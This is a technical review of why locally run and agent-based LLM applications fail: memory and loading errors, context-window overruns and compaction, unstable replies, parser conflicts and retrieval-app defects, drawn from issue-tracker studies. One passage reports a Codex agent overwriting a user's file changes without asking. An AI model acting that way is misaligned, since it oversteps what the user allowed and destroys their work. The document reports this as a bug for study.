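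Loading wastes more memory when several processes load the same model. AWS Neuron's *Checkpoint Loading Framework Capability* describes the simplest approach, in which each process reads the whole checkpoint and keeps only its own share. Eight processes doing this at once with a 140 GB checkpoint would need 1,120 GB of ordinary memory. Loading everything in one process and then distributing it can also fail. awaelchli (2024), in *(3/n) Support 2D Parallelism*, reported that PyTorch's version of that method could run out of memory with Llama 3 70B, and submitted a more efficient one.

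A loaded model needs further memory to generate text. For each token, every layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, which it uses again for all later tokens. Inference engines keep them in a key-value cache so that they don't have to recompute them. Its size in bytes is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for the key and the value. The heads are parallel parts of a layer, each with its own keys and values. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and 32 key-value heads, with 128 numbers per head. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes 2 × 32 × 32 × 128 × 2 = 524,288 bytes, or about half a megabyte. A conversation that fills the model's 4,096-token context window takes 2.1 GB, and six at once take 12.9 GB. The weights alone would fit easily on a 24 GB GPU, but the weights and six such conversations together would not.

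Newer models use less cache per token but allow much longer conversations. Llama 3.1 8B has only 8 key-value heads per layer, which reduces its cache to 131,072 bytes per token. Its context window is 131,072 tokens, so a conversation that fills it needs 17.2 GB of cache, slightly more than the model's 16 GB of weights.

An engine may therefore refuse to start a model even when its weights fit in memory. In a case reproduced by Yu and colleagues, the maximum sequence length was greater than the cache could hold. The user could have fixed this by lowering `max_model_len`. This error can occur before anyone sends a prompt, unlike errors caused by a prompt that is too long for the context window.

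Fine-tuning needs even more memory, because the program must also store a correction for each parameter and running averages of past corrections. A common set-up uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model, not counting memory for the training data being processed.

Yu and colleagues found 79 crashes involving memory. In 54 the GPU ran out of memory, in 18 the computer's ordinary memory ran out, and in 7 the program could not allocate the key-value cache. They named insufficient hardware as the cause of only 36 crashes of any kind, so at least 43 of the 79 must have had another cause, such as a bad setting or a faulty library. Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe a similar case in llama.cpp, an engine for personal computers. They report that an early bug made it miscalculate how much memory to reserve, and it ran out while there was still memory free.

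### What went wrong in 705 reported failures

Yu and colleagues assigned one symptom and one cause to each of the 705 failures they studied. The symptom was a crash in 431 failures (61.1%), incorrect functionality in 239 (33.9%), a hang in 19 (2.7%) and slow performance in 16 (2.3%).

| Cause | Crash | Incorrect functionality | Hang | Slow | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dependencies and incompatibility | 149 | 67 | 4 | 9 | 229 |
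| Insufficient hardware | 36 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 37 |
| Distributed computing | 42 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 54 |
| Incorrect configuration | 72 | 63 | 4 | 2 | 141 |
| Improper use of an API | 32 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| Corrupted files | 15 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Quantization and numerical problems | 31 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 66 |
| Defects in core algorithms | 25 | 22 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| Defects in tokenizers and text processing | 10 | 41 | 0 | 0 | 51 |
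| Unknown | 19 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 431 | 239 | 19 | 16 | 705 |

The first three rows are environment faults. Yu and colleagues report these as 45.7% of all causes, but 320 of 705 is 45.4%. The next two rows are user configuration faults, which number 179 (25.4%) in the paper's text and 181 (25.7%) in its table. The causes add up to 705 only with the table's figure. Neither difference affects the ranking.

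The most common crashes were tensor errors (86), in which the data had the wrong shape, type or values. Mixing 32-bit and 16-bit numbers can cause this. Memory problems caused 79 crashes, and model usage errors, such as failures to load a model or its tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), caused 58. Another 41 crashes came from unsupported operations, 34 from failed builds, 34 from mismatched interfaces (for instance, the wrong number of arguments to a function), 30 from conflicting settings, 29 from problems with devices or clusters, 11 from import errors and 6 from unknown quantization types.

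There were 229 dependency faults but only 11 import errors, which suggests that a bad library rarely causes an error at import. One user tried to fine-tune Llama 3, and the progress bar stayed at 0% for more than five hours because the version of Transformers was outdated. Another user found that a model ran six to seven times slower inside a Docker container (a package that bundles a program with the software it needs) than directly on the same machine, because a quantization library inside the container was faulty. Of the 229 dependency faults, 151 involved incompatible libraries, 46 the operating system or other parts of the host machine, 20 the version of CUDA and 11 the inference engine.

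Fine-tuning accounted for 150 of the failures and inference, meaning the use of a trained model, for 555. User configuration was the leading cause during fine-tuning, where people have to set up training across several GPUs. Environment faults were the leading cause during inference, where people tried to run models on many kinds of machine. Crashes were the most common symptom in both stages. During inference there were at least 307 crashes and at most 223 cases of incorrect functionality, which doesn't support Yu and colleagues' claim that incorrect functionality becomes "a nearly equal concern" at that stage. The minimum of 307 follows from the fine-tuning counts. At least 26 fine-tuning failures were not crashes (16 training anomalies, 7 stalled runs and 3 slow ones), so at most 124 of the crashes occurred during fine-tuning and the rest occurred during inference.

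The three model series differed more than the paper's phrase "systemic homogeneity" implies. Environment and user configuration faults together caused 74% of the failures in Llama and 73% in Qwen, but 58% in DeepSeek. Llama users reported four times as many crashes as cases of incorrect functionality, while DeepSeek users reported almost equal numbers of each.

Yu and colleagues also compared successive releases and concluded that subtler problems replace crashes as models mature. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the share of crashes fell from 81.3% to 61.8% and the share of incorrect functionality rose from 14.0% to 29.4%. These percentages are consistent with totals of 107 failures for Llama 2 and 34 for Llama 3. If those totals are right, reports of incorrect functionality fell from 15 to 10, and their share rose only because crashes fell faster, from 87 to 21. On the same totals, user configuration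 faults fell from 29 cases (27.1%) to 4 (11.8%), which fits the researchers' view that Llama 3 was easier to set up. Software defects rose from 4.7% to 26.5%, but only from 5 cases to 9. Llama 3 had been available for only about a year when the researchers collected their data, compared with 21 months for Llama 2.

Crashes made up 146 of 245 failures in the original Qwen model. Between that model and Qwen2.5, incorrect functionality rose from 20.8% to 40.1% (99 of 247), and data and input faults rose from 8.1% to 18.1%, which Yu and colleagues link to wider use of quantization. However, at least one of the totals must be wrong, because they add up to 492 and the whole collection contains only 449 Qwen failures. Environment faults rose from 31.6% to 45.8% between two DeepSeek releases, but the collection has only 86 DeepSeek failures across six models. The direction of these trends may be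 right, but the figures are too unreliable to measure their size.

### The same failures in other collections

The broader study by Wang and colleagues gives lower shares because it includes bugs of every kind. In their topic model of 26,650 bug reports, model loading in PyTorch accounted for 7.3%, module and attribute errors (the usual signs of missing or mismatched libraries) for 6.5%, and CUDA memory errors for 5.9%. Together these make up roughly 5,250 reports, or one in five. A count limited to bug reports would miss the same problems in the study's separate "core functionality" category, where model files and downloads made up 6.1% of 24,484 issues and processor and memory management another 6.1%.

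Banyongrakkul and colleagues studied finished applications, many of which generate images or video. Of the 915 challenges they found, 115 involved hardware, including 49 with memory, 30 with starting or managing the hardware and 18 with incompatible devices. Another 118 involved the software environment, and 111 involved model files and configuration. These three groups total 344 challenges, or 37.6%. This share falls between the other two, as one might expect for projects that reuse models but also do much else.

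How many of these failures researchers attribute to users depends partly on which issues they study. Yu and colleagues attribute a quarter of the failures in their study to user configuration. Liu, Zhang and colleagues excluded user mistakes and counted only bugs in the inference engines, but still assigned 29% of causes to the environment and 23% to configuration, so a user who cannot get a model to run may well have followed the instructions correctly. The environment causes included 138 incompatibilities with particular hardware or its drivers, 98 version conflicts and 65 problems with supporting libraries.

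Resource management, however, accounted for only 37 of about 1,050 causes in the engines. When an engine runs out of memory on a small GPU, there is no bug to fix, so most reports of this would not have entered the collection.

The libraries' own developers also have trouble with changing interfaces. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025) attributes 32.17% of the bugs it examined in Transformers and 48.19% of those in vLLM to API misuse, meaning code that calls other software incorrectly. These bugs usually cause crashes.

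### Which fixes work

The usual fix for version conflicts is to install a set of versions already tested together. Yu and colleagues recommend using Docker containers and point to Meta's Llama Stack, which supplies ready-made ones. But a container only helps if its contents are right. The container in the slow-performance case had a faulty library, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues found an official vLLM image that lacked a required package.

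The right fix for a memory error depends on what has filled the memory. Quantization shrinks the weights, while a shorter maximum sequence length or fewer simultaneous requests shrinks the key-value cache. Hugging Face's loader can also split a model between GPUs, system memory and disk, which allows models too large for the GPUs to run, but slowly. For fine-tuning, Yu and colleagues suggest parameter-efficient methods, which train only a small number of weights and so store far fewer gradients and optimizer states.

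They also advise using quantized versions that the model's developer has released and tested over converting a model oneself. They suggest a dry run to catch configuration mistakes early. PyTorch's torchtitan, a tool for training large models, can check a multi-GPU configuration without occupying the GPUs.

These remedies follow from the mechanisms, and many clearly solve individual cases, but there is little evidence that they reduce failures overall. Yu and colleagues cite the official containers released by Meta, AMD and Intel as confirmation of their findings. The releases show that the companies saw a problem, but the researchers did not measure whether users had fewer failures afterwards.

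*Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) examines 308 resolved bugs in DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI, which spread large models over many GPUs. Developers fixed 48% of the bugs by changing no more than ten lines of code, for example by adding a check for a library's version or handling a parameter correctly. Fixes for another 20% changed more than 50 lines.

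The 48% figure probably makes the work look easier than it is. The collection contains only bugs with a merged fix, so it leaves out those that nobody could solve. A ten-line patch can also take a long time to find, because the symptom often appears far from its cause and reproducing the bug may require many GPUs.

### Why trackers contain so many of these failures

Loading failures are hard to miss because the program stops, usually with a message that the user can paste into an issue, and the user can do nothing else until somebody solves the problem. They also come before other failures, since everyone who runs a model locally has to install and load it before discovering that it handles long documents badly or gives poor answers in Finnish.

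Quieter failures lack these advantages. Suppose that 100 people cannot load a model and another 100 get slightly worse answers because of a quantization mistake. If 20 people in the first group open an issue and one in the second does, the tracker will show 20 times as many loading failures, although both problems were equally common. Keyword filters like the one Yu and colleagues used can widen this gap.

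Trackers also miss many crashes, because a user can search for an error message, find an existing issue and apply the answer without reporting anything. Researchers often remove duplicate reports too. The counts therefore can't show how often loading fails, but they are better evidence of which loading failures are more common than others, because most loading failures are visible.

Among the bugs that Liu, Zhang and colleagues collected, 132 of the 136 failures while setting up an engine were crashes. Of the 132 failures while converting a model to the engine's format, 108 were crashes, but in 8 the engine gave no warning and wrote a faulty model file that looked complete. In one of these, llama.cpp accepted a broken input file and produced a new model from it. Anyone who got strange answers from that model would have had little reason to suspect the conversion.

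## Context-length overruns

A model that loads and runs correctly can still receive a request that is too long for it. The limit is the context window, and the reply counts towards it as well as the prompt:

input tokens + tokens reserved for output ≤ context window

OpenAI's documentation page for GPT-6 Astra lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens and a maximum output of 128,000. The maximum input is the remaining 922,000, so a prompt of 950,000 tokens would be too long even though it is smaller than the window.

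### What fills the window

The harness sends the instructions and tool descriptions with every call, so they take up part of the context before the user types anything. In *MCP Server Tool Returns Accurate Data But Final Report Contains Hallucinated Metrics*, a thread on the forum for the agent framework CrewAI, a user had connected an agent to a service with 63 tools. Describing all of them to one agent was enough to reach the limit. The application also kept summarising its context in an endless loop, presumably because summarising a conversation does not shorten the tool descriptions.

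The rest consists of the user's messages, retrieved documents, the model's earlier replies and the results of tools, which pile up as an agent works. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions of Claude Code and Codex from 43 developers' everyday work between September 2025 and June 2026. The median call to the model contained about 119,000 tokens of history and 875 new ones, and the reply was 214 tokens long. When the context grew between calls, it grew by about 1,700 tokens on average in Claude Code and 1,800 in Codex. At the Codex rate, a 200,000-token window would fill after about 110 calls and a million-token window after about 560. One session in ten had at least 135 calls that followed a tool result.

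### Rejection, truncation and compaction

In the simplest case, the model's provider rejects the request. In *Some trubles with node "AI Agent"*, a user of the workflow automation program n8n asked an agent for a yes-or-no answer on whether a certain code referred to a well. The agent appears to have fetched everything in an Elasticsearch database. The request came to 301,504 tokens, almost all of them text, and the limit was 64,000.

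An application can avoid the error by truncating the input, or cutting off whatever doesn't fit. Another n8n user reported in *Size limitations of data returned by AI Agents tools?* that an agent might receive only a handful of the records a tool had returned, and the user could not tell which part of the system was removing the rest. If asked how many records there were, the agent could give the wrong number without warning.

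Coding agents usually compact the conversation instead. According to the blog post *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex keeps only a summary and up to 20,000 tokens of the user's most recent messages. It discards the model's earlier replies, tool results and the contents of files it has read. Codex compacts when the context reaches 90% of the window, or sooner if the user sets a lower limit.

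Compaction can also fail outright. *Codex CLI Context Compaction Under GPT-5.5* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a failure in which the request to compact the history fails, Codex sends the same oversized history to the same service, and the request fails again.

### Ten thousand records instead of one

Chen and colleagues describe CrewAI issue 3843, in which a user wanted a single record from Elasticsearch and the agent retrieved ten thousand. The harness added them all to the context, the next request exceeded the context window, and the agent crashed. Elasticsearch returns at most ten thousand records for an ordinary search by default, so the tool may have requested the maximum.

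How far the request overshot depends on the size of the records. If each one took 200 tokens, or roughly 800 characters, the total would be:

10,000 × 200 = 2,000,000 tokens

That is more than 15 times a 128,000-token window and over twice the maximum input of GPT-6 Astra. The record the user wanted would have taken 200 tokens.

| Tokens per record | Total for 10,000 records | Share of GPT-6 Astra's maximum input |
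|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 500,000 | 54% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 108% |
| 200 | 2,000,000 | 217% |
| 500 | 5,000,000 | 542% |

A request containing all ten thousand records would fit in the context window only if they averaged less than about 92 tokens each. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and doubles the rate for prompts above 272,000 tokens. At 50 tokens per record, the request would cost about $10, while sending only the one useful record would cost $0.0005. Each later call would send all the records again, for about $1 if the provider still had them in its cache.

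Tools that read documents can cause the same problem. In *PDF urls breaking research task by exceeding context window*, an agent failed only when it tried to read PDFs from the web. Users concluded that the PDF reader had filled the context at once.

### The edits missing from the summary

In Codex issue 5957, the agent had edited several files in a Java repository when the harness compacted its context. Chen and colleagues report that the resulting summary left out those edits. Nothing crashed, but the agent then produced a new plan and waited for the user, as if the task had just begun.

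Vaughan's description of Codex, which may be of a later version, suggests how this can happen. The agent edits files through tool calls, and after compaction, a record of those edits can remain in its context only in the summary. The edited files were still on disk, and comparing them with the last saved version would have revealed the changes, but the agent's context no longer contained any sign that there were changes to look for.

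Repeated compaction makes such losses more likely. Codex keeps only the newest summary, so a detail from an old tool result survives only if every summary repeats it. Zhu and colleagues found that Codex sessions with at least one compaction had an average of 4.2. If each summary independently has a 90% chance of keeping a particular detail, that detail has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of surviving four compactions and about a 3% chance of surviving 34, the 99th percentile for these sessions.

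### How many reports involve context length

Chen and colleagues attributed 11 of their 255 agent-reactive bugs (4.3%) to context overflow.

| Project | Crash | Silent error | Hang | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini CLI | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| LangChain | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| CrewAI | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 1 | 11 |

All 4 overflows in the frameworks caused crashes, compared with 2 of the 7 in the coding tools. Developers merged a fix for 2 of the 11, blamed the model for 1, discussed 3 without settling where the fix belonged, and took no part in the other 5. They were absent from a smaller share of discussions in the collection as a whole (38 of 255), but 11 cases are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the difference.

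The count also includes only failures that depend on a particular response from the model, so it would exclude a failure caused by a user pasting in a document that is too long. In Gemini CLI issue 7223, the model returned nothing, often after a tool had loaded a large set of files. Chen and colleagues count that as an empty response.

Zhang and colleagues attributed 163 of 3,864 bugs in coding tools (4.2%) to exceeded memory or context. This category would include both prompts that are too long and programs that run out of ordinary memory on a large codebase. They attributed another 38 bugs (1.0%) to compaction that removed critical information, and 18 to lost conversation history, which can have causes other than overruns or compaction. Overruns and faulty compaction together therefore account for between 38 and 219 of the bugs (1.0% to 5.7%).

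Wang and colleagues name "tokenizer context length" as a recurring challenge and list tokenization problems among their bug topics. Their largest bug topic accounts for 7.6% of 26,650 reports, so tokenization must account for less. Tokenization's share would be an upper limit for overruns, because a tokenizer can also fail on a short text.

### Have larger windows solved the problem?

Context windows have grown quickly. In December 2025, eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding* reported a limit of 400,000 tokens for GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra accepted more than twice as many tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) listed a window of one million. The 301,504-token request about the well would fit in either of these newer windows, but ten thousand records of 200 tokens each would still overflow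 both.

Long sessions keep growing until something stops them. Zhu and colleagues found at least one compaction in 9.7% of their sessions, and 86.5% of compactions happened while the agent was mid-task. SyFI TraceLab's *How many context compactions does a coding session undergo?* reports a similar figure, 8.8% of 8,058 sessions, for a larger version of the data. Both infer compaction from a sudden, lasting fall of at least 64,000 tokens, so they miss compactions that removed fewer tokens.

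In the original data, 18.4% of Codex sessions included a compaction, compared with 4.5% of Claude Code sessions. Zhu and colleagues note that this is consistent with Codex's shorter context window. But Codex sessions were also longer, averaging 136 model calls to Claude Code's 52. Codex still had more compactions per thousand calls (5.7, compared with 2.0 in Claude Code), so session length explains only some of the gap. Claude Code's larger window may well explain much of the rest.

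Users continued to report lost information as context windows grew. *Context Loss and How to Prevent It* (2025) describes a long session in which Claude was converting code to one agreed style. After a compaction, Claude wrote the style rule into the project's instruction file but then broke the rule in the last batch of files. In 2026, the user in *Codex agent stuck in infinite read/search loop ("Context automatically compacted") on macOS* watched an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol read files, compact its context and read the same files again for more than three hours without editing anything.

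A large context window doesn't help much if the harness compacts the context long before the window is full. In *Frustrated with aggressive context compaction before plan execution*, a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, a user complained that early compaction removed detailed plans from the context during execution, despite an advertised window of a million tokens. The user asked for a setting to control the compaction threshold.

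Larger context windows have probably prevented many crashes from moderately long inputs. The shift from crashes to lost information seems to come from automatic compaction, which is why the coding tools and the frameworks differ in the counts by Chen and colleagues. None of these counts covers the same tool before and after its window grew, so the size of either effect is unknown.

### Remedies and what they cost

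The simplest precaution is to count the tokens before sending the request, which requires a tokenizer for each supported model or an extra request to the provider. Counting would have caught the overflow in CrewAI issue 3843, but the harness would still have needed a rule for what to remove.

IPVM's *Every LLM Tool Call Needs an Output Budget* recommends limiting how much each tool may return, but this can cut the useful part. If a tool returned 10,000 records of 200 tokens each, a 2,000-token budget would show the agent only the first 10. If the records were in random order, the chance that the right one was among those 10 would be one in a thousand. A note that the result is incomplete at least lets the model request more.

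Developers may have to limit tool output themselves. In *Large Outputs from the Tools*, a CrewAI user found no built-in way to do this and still got the context-length error after setting `max_tokens` to a small number. That setting limits the model's reply, not the text that a tool adds to the prompt. Another user, in *Problem with context window using tools*, tried writing the output to a temporary file, but an agent that reads the whole file puts the same text back into its context.

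Paging returns the results in portions. At 100 records per page, each page in the example would take 20,000 tokens, and reading all 100 pages would need at least 100 model calls. If the harness kept every page in the history, the 47th would push the input past GPT-6 Astra's maximum. Paging therefore works only if the agent stops early or the harness discards pages after use. Filtering in the database is better where possible because it returns only the records that match the query, but the model has to write the query correctly.

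*TRACE and the Context Compression Instability Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) recommends checking each compaction summary when the harness creates it. If a model does the checking, it has to reread the old history. For 180,000 tokens, that would cost $1.44 at the input price given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, or about 4 cents if the history is still in the provider's cache. The user would also have to wait for the check to finish.

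The harness can also mark items such as safety rules so that compaction never removes them. Vaughan (2026) describes one such method, CWL, which requires developers to annotate every tool call with its type and its links to other calls. Protected items also take up room for the rest of the session. In one test, an agent completed 89 tasks in a single 80-million-token session, with no measurable loss of accuracy compared with a fresh session for each task. But if each task could succeed in a fresh session, none of them required remembering earlier tasks, whereas the Java edits did depend on earlier ones.

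## Unstable prompts and replies the program cannot parse

A prompt that fits in the context window can still produce a reply that the program can't use. Developers often blame "prompt instability", a term used for three different problems. The same prompt can produce different replies on different runs, a small change in wording can change the reply a great deal, and a prompt that works well with one model can work badly with its replacement. These problems have different causes, so a fix for one may not help with the others.

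### Different replies to the same prompt

Programs normally choose tokens with some randomness, but at a temperature of 0 they take the most probable one, so the same prompt should always produce the same reply.

In practice, replies from hosted models still vary, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. According to *GYROval* (2026), the lab collected 1,000 replies from a large open-weight model at temperature 0 and got 80 different ones. The replies vary because computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply depends on that token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism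 in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the GPUs can also change the reply.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature 0. About 24% of runs with gpt-4o-mini produced a distinct output, as did 9% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Most of the words stayed the same, so a reader might not care about the differences, but a JSON parser fails if even one quotation mark is missing.

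Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, describe such a failure in h2oGPT, a document-processing application. Its finance module needs a reply in JSON, but GPT-3, given the same instruction each time, occasionally wrote a Python tuple (a list in round brackets), which the module could not decode. At other times the JSON was valid but lacked a dollar sign or had a date in the wrong format.

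People who run their own models can remove this variation by making the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% from doing so. Fixing the order makes failures easier to reproduce, but not necessarily rarer, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, asked nine models for JSON and checked the replies with a program. At temperature 0, Claude Haiku 4.5 began all 475 of its first attempts with a code fence (the three backticks that mark text as code) despite being told not to, and a strict parser rejected all of them.

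### Large changes after small rewording

Every word of a prompt can affect the probabilities of the tokens that follow. In the repeated-prompt experiment, slight changes to the inputs raised the share of distinct outputs to 57% for gpt-4o-mini and 27% for Llama. Some of that increase may be appropriate, since a different question can require a different answer. A change of format is harder to justify, but Verma cites an experiment by Liu and Meng in which paraphrases with the same content caused a model to switch from the requested format to conversational prose, even at temperature 0.

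Developers can't prevent this by keeping the prompt template fixed, because users write part of the prompt. The music recommender might return JSON for "light music for bedtime" but a friendly paragraph for "could you help me find something to fall asleep to?"

Developers can also make a prompt less reliable by adding instructions to it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that models followed each requirement less accurately, on average, as the prompt stated more of them, and that the effect was stronger in smaller models. Adding an instruction about a reply's format may therefore make the model less likely to follow an earlier one about its length.

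### A new model behind an old prompt

The same study compared three versions of gpt-4o and three of Llama 3 70B. Most updates left behaviour stable or improved it, but performance got worse in 22.9% of cases. Performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the requirements that the prompt didn't state, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. The August 2024 version of gpt-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to "produce skimmable outputs". An application can depend on behaviour of the old model that its developers didn't specify in the prompt.

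A parser can also depend on such a habit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no fenced replies in Verma's 502 attempts, but Sonnet 5 produced 41 in 313. A program that passed replies straight to a JSON parser would have failed on about one in eight of Sonnet 5's replies because of the fences. The model may not be the only cause, because Verma ran Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0 and Sonnet 5 at its default temperature, the only one available.

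*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found similar losses when newer models judged search results using an old prompt. Major overhauls caused severe losses, while later refinements of the same model caused fewer. The paper calls the assumption that a newer model is a "drop-in" replacement "fundamentally flawed".

### LangChain issue 1358

In the LangChain issue about an unparseable greeting, the model and the template didn't match. The user had combined ConversationChatAgent, a ready-made LangChain agent, with flan-t5-xl, a model from Hugging Face. According to Chen and colleagues, the parser looked for three markers in each reply: "Thought:" before the model's reasoning, "Action:" before the name of a tool, and "Action Input:" before the tool's input. The model's reply, "Assistant, how can I help you today?", had none of them, so the parser could not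 extract an action. It raised the exception "Could not parse LLM output", which stopped the program.

The harness had no way to handle a reply without markers, even a greeting in correct English that a person could have answered. Its format suited some models, but users could plug in others.

The program could treat any unmarked reply as the final answer. That would work for the greeting, but if the model had tried to call a tool and misspelled "Action:", the user would see the failed tool call as the answer.

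Deepak S V, in *Improving Resilience of MRKL Agent*, fixed the same problem differently in another LangChain agent. The harness sends the model a message naming the missing marker, for example "Missing 'Action:' after 'Thought:'", and lets it try again. This requires another model call and helps only if the model can follow the correction. The fix was aimed especially at gpt-3.5-turbo, and a weaker model might repeat the greeting.

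A later version of LangChain's chat parser looks for fields named "action" and "action_input" instead, but it can still raise the same error. LangChain's help page on such errors, *OUTPUT_PARSING_FAILURE*, recommends using tool calling or another structured format instead of a parser where possible. It also suggests more precise instructions or a more capable model.

### Template conflicts and ignored instructions

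When a reply doesn't match the format the parser needs, Chen and colleagues call the failure a message template conflict. They found 49 among their 255 agent-reactive bugs (19.2%). Another 67 (26.3%) were instruction non-compliance, in which the harness could read the reply but the model had not followed its task instructions. This was the most common trigger in the collection, just ahead of bad tool arguments.

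| Project | All agent-reactive bugs | Template conflicts | Instruction non-compliance |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Codex | 82 | 7 (0 crashes, 7 silent) | 36 (0 crashes, 31 silent) |
| Gemini CLI | 90 | 3 (0 crashes, 1 silent) | 24 (1 crash, 19 silent) |
| LangChain | 47 | 23 (18 crashes, 3 silent) | 4 (1 crash, 1 silent) |
| CrewAI | 36 | 16 (3 crashes, 8 silent) | 3 (0 crashes, 3 silent) |
| Total | 255 | 49 (21 crashes, 19 silent) | 67 (2 crashes, 54 silent) |

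Template conflicts account for 39 of the 83 bugs in the two frameworks (47%), but only 10 of the 172 in the two coding tools (6%). Chen and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because OpenAI and Google design their tools and models to work together, while framework users combine one parser with many models. The age of the projects may also matter, because the collection goes back to the start of each tracker, and LangChain's tracker includes issues about agents that parsed free text.

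A model's failure to follow instructions is much harder to notice. In Codex issue 5807, the agent overwrote a user's changes to a file without asking. The user suggested that the harness record each file's version and check it before applying an edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level".

Developers merged changes to the harness for 18 of the 49 template conflicts but only 11 of the 67 cases of non-compliance. They blamed the model in 5 and 22 cases, respectively. The merged changes mostly took three forms:

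- **Tolerant parsing.** LangChain 12077 removes the label "SQLQuery:", which the model had put in front of a database query.
- **Prompt reminders.** LangChain 5163 adds a reminder to put the JSON in a code block. This is the same fence that Verma's prompt prohibited, so the right format depends entirely on the parser.
- **Runtime guards.** Gemini CLI 1484 adds protection against infinite loops, for cases in which the agent keeps repeating work.

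Each extra form of reply that a parser accepts creates another chance of misreading one. In LangChain issue 11408, a program asked whether a document was relevant and could accept only "YES" or "NO". The model's answer, "Not relevant (NO)", caused an error. LangChain's *Make BooleanOutputParser more robust to non-binary responses* fixed this by accepting longer answers. But a parser that only searched for the word "no" would also reject a document after the reply "Relevant, no question", without raising an error.

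### How developers change their prompts

Issue reports show prompts after they have failed, whereas Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) studied how developers edit them. They describe their paper, *Prompting in the Wild*, as the first empirical study of how prompts change in LLM applications. They started with a public collection of prompts from 20,598 Python projects, removed very short and non-English prompts, and kept projects with at least 50 stars, 10 contributors and six months of development. By comparing successive versions of the files up to August 2024, they found 1,262 prompt changes in 243 repositories.

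Many of these edits made more than one change, for a total of 1,463 changes. Additions made up 30.1%, changes of meaning 25.5%, rephrasings 17.4% and removals 8.8%. Because additions outnumber removals, prompts tend to grow, which matters if models follow each requirement less reliably as the number of requirements increases. Of the 942 changes to a specific part of a prompt, 569 concerned detailed instructions and constraints, and only two changed the main task.

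Few developers explained their prompt changes. Of 931 commit messages, 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt, but 142 of those were as general as "Update prompts". Only the other 62 (6.7% of all messages) contained specific information, and three of them mentioned a change of technology, such as "adjust prompt for gpt-4-turbo". Someone who later wonders why a prompt contains a strange sentence will usually find no explanation in the project's history, and may delete a sentence that prevents a failure.

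The researchers also used an LLM to look for edits that made a prompt contradict itself. It flagged 205, and two of the researchers confirmed 15:

- Eight contained conflicting instructions. One prompt said that chapters should not be short and later added "Keep it short!"
- Four had a damaged structure, such as a closing tag in the wrong place.
- Three had a mismatch between an instruction and its format. A developer changed "Buy some movies" to "Watch some movies" but left the action tag as "BUY".

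In the last example, the program could buy a film that the user only wanted to watch, even if a parser could read the tag. Fifteen of 1,262 is 1.2%, but the true number may be higher because nobody checked the edits the LLM didn't flag.

Tafreshipour and colleagues then tried to check whether prompt edits had worked. Of 101 projects with documented prompt changes, only 7 had test cases or example inputs that the researchers could run. The replies changed as intended in four projects, stayed the same in two and changed in an unintended way in one. Seven projects are too few to estimate how often edits fail, but the lack of runnable tests or examples in the other 94 suggests that most developers had no ready way to check their edits. This may be one reason prompt templates were among the slowest topics to resolve in Wang and colleagues' study, at 654.8 hours.

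### Defects in 100 retrieval-based applications

Shao and colleagues studied applications that search a database for relevant passages and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. They selected 100 such projects on GitHub, using the versions available on 22 May 2024, and read more than 3,000 issue reports. They sorted the 320 confirmed defect reports they found into patterns, then checked every application for each pattern, whether or not a user had reported it.

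| Defect pattern | Applications affected |
|---|---:|
| **Poorly built prompts and queries** | |
| Unclear context in the prompt | 77 of 100 |
| Imprecise retrieval | 45 of 100 |
| **Misunderstood interfaces** | |
| Prompt exceeds the context limit | 85 of 100 |
| No check on the format of the model's input | 83 of 100 |
| Unnecessary output | 36 of 100 |
| Incompatible output format | 26 of 100 |
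| Documents split in the wrong places | 22 of 100 |
| Unsuitable text embedding | 15 of 100 |
| Database entries that overwrite each other | 8 of 100 |
| Connection lost between infrequent requests | 11 of 13 |
| **Neglect of the software around the model** | |
| Poor management of conversation history | 44 of 100 |
| Missing restrictions in the prompt | 14 of 100 |
| Poor error handling | 10 of 100 |
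| No final output | 21 of 24 |
| **Poor system management** | |
| Inefficient use of memory | 23 of 100 |
| Competition for resources | 12 of 13 |
| Later tasks out of step with the model | 10 of 13 |
| Privacy violation | 10 of 19 |

The smaller denominators count only the applications that needed to guard against the defect. Of the 100 applications, 77 had more than three types of defect. The rows add up to 552, slightly more than the 546 defects the paper reports. Either total gives an average of about five and a half of the 18 patterns per application.

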